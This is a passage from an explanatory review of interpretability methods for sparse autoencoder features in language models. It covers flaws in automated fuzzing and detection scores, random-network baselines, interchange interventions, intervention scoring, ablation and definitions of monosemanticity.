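The activating texts can also be too easy. If reasoning in ordinary text nearly always comes with words such as "wait" and "therefore", a feature that responds only to those words will fire almost entirely on reasoning. The label "reasoning" would then match nearly every activating text, and precision would look very high. In their study of reasoning features, Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such features. Reasoning varies greatly from text to text, while the words that accompany it are stable, and a penalty on the number or size of active features can favour the stable part. They also inserted such words into non-reasoning text and found false firings that ordinary activating examples would seldom include.

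### A rule that never reads the label

A detection or fuzzing score is evidence about a label only if the scorer needs the label to achieve that score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this on 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of correct answers on activating and non-activating texts, is 0.5 at chance. The language models that did the scoring averaged 0.838, while a simple rule that ignores both the label and the text got 0.979.

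The rule answers yes if the middle token of the text is marked. It works because of how Neuronpedia's software prepares the texts. The activating texts are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the feature activates most strongly on the ninth token, so that token is nearly always marked. In the non-activating texts, the software picks tokens to mark with a random number generator that it resets to the same starting point each time. It therefore marks the same positions each time, and the ninth is almost never among them.

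The number of marked tokens also helps reveal whether a text is activating. Activating texts had 1.9 marked tokens on average and non-activating ones had 3.6. A rule based only on this number scored 0.969. In a smaller set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, covering 12 features, the texts weren't centred and the middle-token rule scored only 0.552. The counting rule scored 0.981 on those runs, compared with 0.794 for the language models. A recent version of delphi has a similar flaw. It always marks the same position in non-activating texts of a given length, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978.

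Neuronpedia didn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had been in use. If the marks in the non-activating texts were instead at random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule's result is more secure because it doesn't depend on the positions.

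Limited evidence suggests that the language models didn't use the middle-token cue. Chen looked at three scorers on the 16 texts where the cue gives the wrong answer. The scorers correctly accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 activating texts in which the middle token was unmarked, and all three correctly rejected the five non-activating texts in which it was marked. A scorer that followed the cue would also have scored much higher than 0.838 overall.

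It is unclear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They tended to do better on features for which the counting rule did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, but features with sharp, isolated firings may be easier for both. Chen didn't find that the flaws change which features score highest, although the test used a different kind of score on only 49 features and could have missed a moderate effect. So the published rankings may well be sound. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 can't by itself show that a label is good when a rule that doesn't use the label scores higher on the same texts.

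Chen found another problem in delphi that is relevant to the "only" claim. Delphi uses the same random seed to pick examples for the labelling model and for the test, so 10 of the 50 activating test texts for each feature had already been used to write the label. A label is likely to fit the examples it was written from, which would inflate p.

The proposed controls are mostly cheap:

- **Matched marks.** Give each non-activating text the mark positions of a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. Let d be the largest difference in how often any set of mark patterns occurs in the two groups. No rule that sees only the marks can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + d) ÷ 2, and matching makes d zero, so every such rule drops to 0.5. Chen proves this but hasn't yet built a test set this way.
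- **Random cropping.** Cut the texts so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere. Chen did build such texts, and the position of a token then gave away almost nothing about whether the feature fired on it.
- **A label-free baseline.** Report the best score that any rule gets without the label, next to the scorer's own.
- **Shuffled labels.** Score each feature with another feature's label. A scorer that relies on the label should fall to chance.

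Chen applied the last control to detection, using a commercial decision model called Jev as the scorer on 50 of the GPT-2 features. Its balanced accuracy was 0.803 with the right labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones. Detection texts have no marks, so nearly all of the scorer's advantage must have come from the labels. The 0.803 still combines p and q, and the estimate of q is the least reliable because there were only five non-activating texts per feature.

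## Why neither failure settles what the feature does in the model

Precision and recall only describe when a feature fires, even if they are measured exactly. People who label a feature "Arabic script" often also mean that the model uses the feature to represent Arabic script when it predicts the next token. This is a causal claim about how the model's output would change if the feature's value changed, and a record of firings can't establish it.

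A claim about when an SAE feature fires can be false while a claim about what the feature does is true, or vice versa. In the SAE's equations, a feature's precision and recall under any label depend only on its encoder, while its effect on later layers also depends on its decoder direction dᵢ. Replacing dᵢ with an unrelated direction would leave every firing unchanged but completely change the feature's effect.

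In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examine features' encoder and decoder directions separately. In the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many encoder directions match a coherent group of input tokens, but almost no decoder directions match a coherent group of output tokens. In the last layer, more than half of the decoder directions do. A feature can also change which tokens the next layer attends to without making any particular output word more likely.

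### Swapping a value between two prompts

Huang and colleagues distinguish concepts that a neuron encodes from concepts that the model uses. They test for use with an interchange intervention, which they illustrate with a neuron labelled "years" and a model that always completes "The year after Y is" correctly:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
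3. Check the answer. If the model gets the year from this neuron, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a form that the model uses for this task.

A neuron with perfect precision and recall can fail this test. Suppose its activation is exactly 5 on every year and 0 on everything else. The swap replaces 5 with 5, so the answer stays the same. The neuron encodes that a year is present but not which year. The model might still use that information, for example to predict a number rather than a noun, so the failure is evidence against only one possible causal role. Huang and colleagues accept this limit. They regard success on a single task as strong evidence for a label, while each failure only weakens the case for it.

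Their actual experiments used 12 other tasks that GPT-2 XL can solve, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. They swapped groups of neurons and counted how often the answer changed as expected. On most tasks, neurons chosen by OpenAI's labels did about as well as random ones. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen directly for being active on the concept's tokens and inactive on others. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

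This is weaker evidence of a gap between when a neuron fires and how the model uses it than it may seem, because even OpenAI's best labels had poor precision and recall, so many of these neurons probably weren't good detectors. The neurons chosen by their activations were better detectors, at least on the test prompts, and they affected the answers. In the first layer, the best 20% of them accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. So for large groups of neurons, firing behaviour was a useful guide to causal role.

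### Interpretable features in random networks

Models with random weights provide a clearer case of good scores without a learned causal role. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and then trained SAEs on them. The randomized models predict text very badly and have no learned computation for a feature to take part in. The researchers labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels with fuzzing and detection. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained models, though the gap was larger for the smallest models.

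A likely reason is that random weights preserve a lot of information about the input. A token enters the network as the same list of numbers every time it occurs, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on a single word. For example, the strongest examples of one feature from a randomised network all had "small" as the active token. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced each token's list with new random numbers at every occurrence, and the scores fell to near chance.

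Features in random networks did differ from those in trained networks in that they tended to fire on one token or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, and some of these features still had labels with high scores. When Bricken and colleagues earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, many of the resulting features also responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

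A feature that fires on every occurrence of the word "small" and on nothing else has perfect precision and recall for that word, whether or not the network does anything useful with the feature. If features from random networks score about as well as features from trained ones, a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

Detection scores may not distinguish a trained language model from a random one, but they do distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 for a trained SAE and only 0.54 for one with random weights. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores can't establish that SAEs find something meaningful in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing meaningful there.

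### Labelling features by their effects

Some features have the opposite profile, with a clear effect on the output but no simple description of where they fire. Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring to find them:

1. Take 40 texts on which the feature fires, and cut each one off at the first token that activates it.
2. On ten of them, increase the feature's activation and record which next tokens become more likely. A language model writes a label from these tokens.
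3. On the other 30, let the model under study write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the increased activation.
4. Have a scorer read each version and estimate the probability of the label as a description of what the passage contains more of.

The score is the average of

log p(label | changed text) − log p(label | normal text)

If the intervention raises the label's probability from 1% to 4%, that text contributes ln 4, or about 1.39. With a strong enough intervention, almost any feature can make the model produce the same few words, which are easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's predictions.

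In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that were harder to describe by their firings were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects. Early layers showed little sign of this. Because each feature had two labels, one written from its firings and one from its effects, the result doesn't mean that a label with a poor fuzzing score is likely to describe the feature's effects well.

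One feature makes the model write words associated with reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6 because it fires in contexts where such words are likely to come next. Suppose another feature fires on the token before every occurrence of "reputation" and never on the word itself. Tested token by token under the label "reputation", it would have zero precision and zero recall, even though it always promotes the word. "Places where 'reputation' is likely to come next" would be a better label, but to apply it, a scorer would have to predict the text about as well as the model does.

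In a smaller, real example, the DNA feature fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT". When Bricken and colleagues turned the feature off there, the model got worse at predicting the DNA that follows. The firing counts against the label "DNA" because punctuation isn't DNA, but it is consistent with the claim that the model uses the feature to predict DNA.

Increasing a feature's activation shows what the feature can make the model do at the chosen strength. It doesn't show that the model relies on the feature in ordinary use. Testing whether it does requires removing the feature.

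### Setting a feature to zero

The usual way to remove a feature is ablation, which sets its activation to zero. Bricken and colleagues did this with their Arabic script feature. They ran text through the model up to the feature's layer, subtracted the feature's contribution, fᵢ(x) dᵢ, at every token, and then ran the rest of the model. Without the feature, the model was worse at predicting Arabic script. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The effects were larger where the feature had been more active.

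This is good evidence for the causal claim, because the SAE was trained only to reconstruct the layer's activations, without information about how the model uses them. But both kinds of firing error affect what an ablation can show.

Low recall can hide a concept's importance. On the "al-" prefixes that the Arabic feature misses, fᵢ(x) is already zero, so ablation subtracts nothing and the predictions can't change. In this one-layer model, a feature's activation at one token affects only the prediction made at that token, so

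average effect over the concept's tokens = recall × average effect on those where the feature fires

Suppose that ablation raises the model's loss by 0.5 wherever the feature fires on its concept. With a recall of 0.6, the average increase over all the concept's tokens is 0.30. With a recall of 0.06 it is 0.03, which is easy to mistake for no effect. The model may depend on the concept just as much in both cases, with other features carrying it where this one is silent. (In deeper models the formula is only approximate, because removing a feature at one token can also affect later tokens.)

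A missing effect therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept or doesn't use it, because other features may carry it even on tokens where the ablated feature fires. Several other features respond to Arabic script, so a better test would set all the known Arabic features to zero together. Even that test could miss some information about Arabic, because the SAE's features recover only 79% of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions.

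When a feature has low precision, an effect credited to the concept may come from something else. About a fifth of the Arabic feature's firings are on other text, and ablating the feature removes those too. They probably matter little here because most are weak. If we suppose that the effect is proportional to activation, and that correct firings average 5 and false ones 0.5, Arabic text accounts for 0.81 × 5 ÷ (0.81 × 5 + 0.19 × 0.5), or 98%, of the total effect.

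The problem is much worse for a feature that fires equally strongly on legal text, recipes and chess. If ablating it makes the model perform worse on average, the entire drop could come from chess. A researcher who knows it only as the "legal text" feature would then wrongly conclude that the model uses it for law. Measuring the effect separately on legal and non-legal text would reveal the mistake.

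It also helps to compare the effect with that of ablating another feature. Liu and Deng did this for features whose decoder directions favour a coherent group of tokens. They set each feature to zero on the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the model's score for the feature's top token. They then repeated this with a feature of matched size that fired at the same layer and position but didn't favour a coherent group. The first feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Because they tested only the strongest activations, the result may not hold for weak ones.

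### What makes a feature monosemantic

Researchers often call a feature monosemantic if it has a single meaning, but they test for this in different ways. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) identifies five criteria: a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

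The paper argues that a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation and splitting it further does not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Other criteria are either inconclusive evidence or properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. On this view, a feature can have high precision and recall without being monosemantic, or be monosemantic despite low values. Zhang and Wang similarly hold that success in predicting activations from a label is relevant evidence of monosemanticity, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

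The "reputation" feature supports this argument, since it is hard to describe by its inputs but may well carry a single variable. The single-token features of random networks also support it, since they are easy to describe by their inputs even though the network has learned nothing. But they also show that "causally relevant" needs a clearer meaning, because changing a feature in a random network changes the output too. As Heap and colleagues acknowledge, one could say that such a network performs a basic computation by preserving the structure of its input. The definition excludes these features only if relevance means contributing to something the model has learned to do.

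The argument is most useful for the feature that fires on "short". Based on when it fires, the feature appears to have one meaning, but through absorption it also carries the information that the word starts with "S". It therefore has two causal roles, and separating them better explains how the model spells the word. When the roles are separated, the feature fails both defining conditions, even though the label "short" could have perfect precision and recall.

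Even if these conditions are the right ones, a causal test can give a misleading result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted parts of SAEs to random or nearly random values and tested whether the features could still be used to edit facts. In one example, they transferred some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72, and SAEs whose decoder directions were held close to random starting points scored 0.73.

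Those directions were less random than this suggests, because training could change them a lot. The researchers required each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting point. Scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 when the decoder directions were completely fixed, so learning does improve the score somewhat. But the researchers also trained the choice of which feature values to transfer, so a high score shows that a group of features can edit a fact, not that any one of them has a single causal role.
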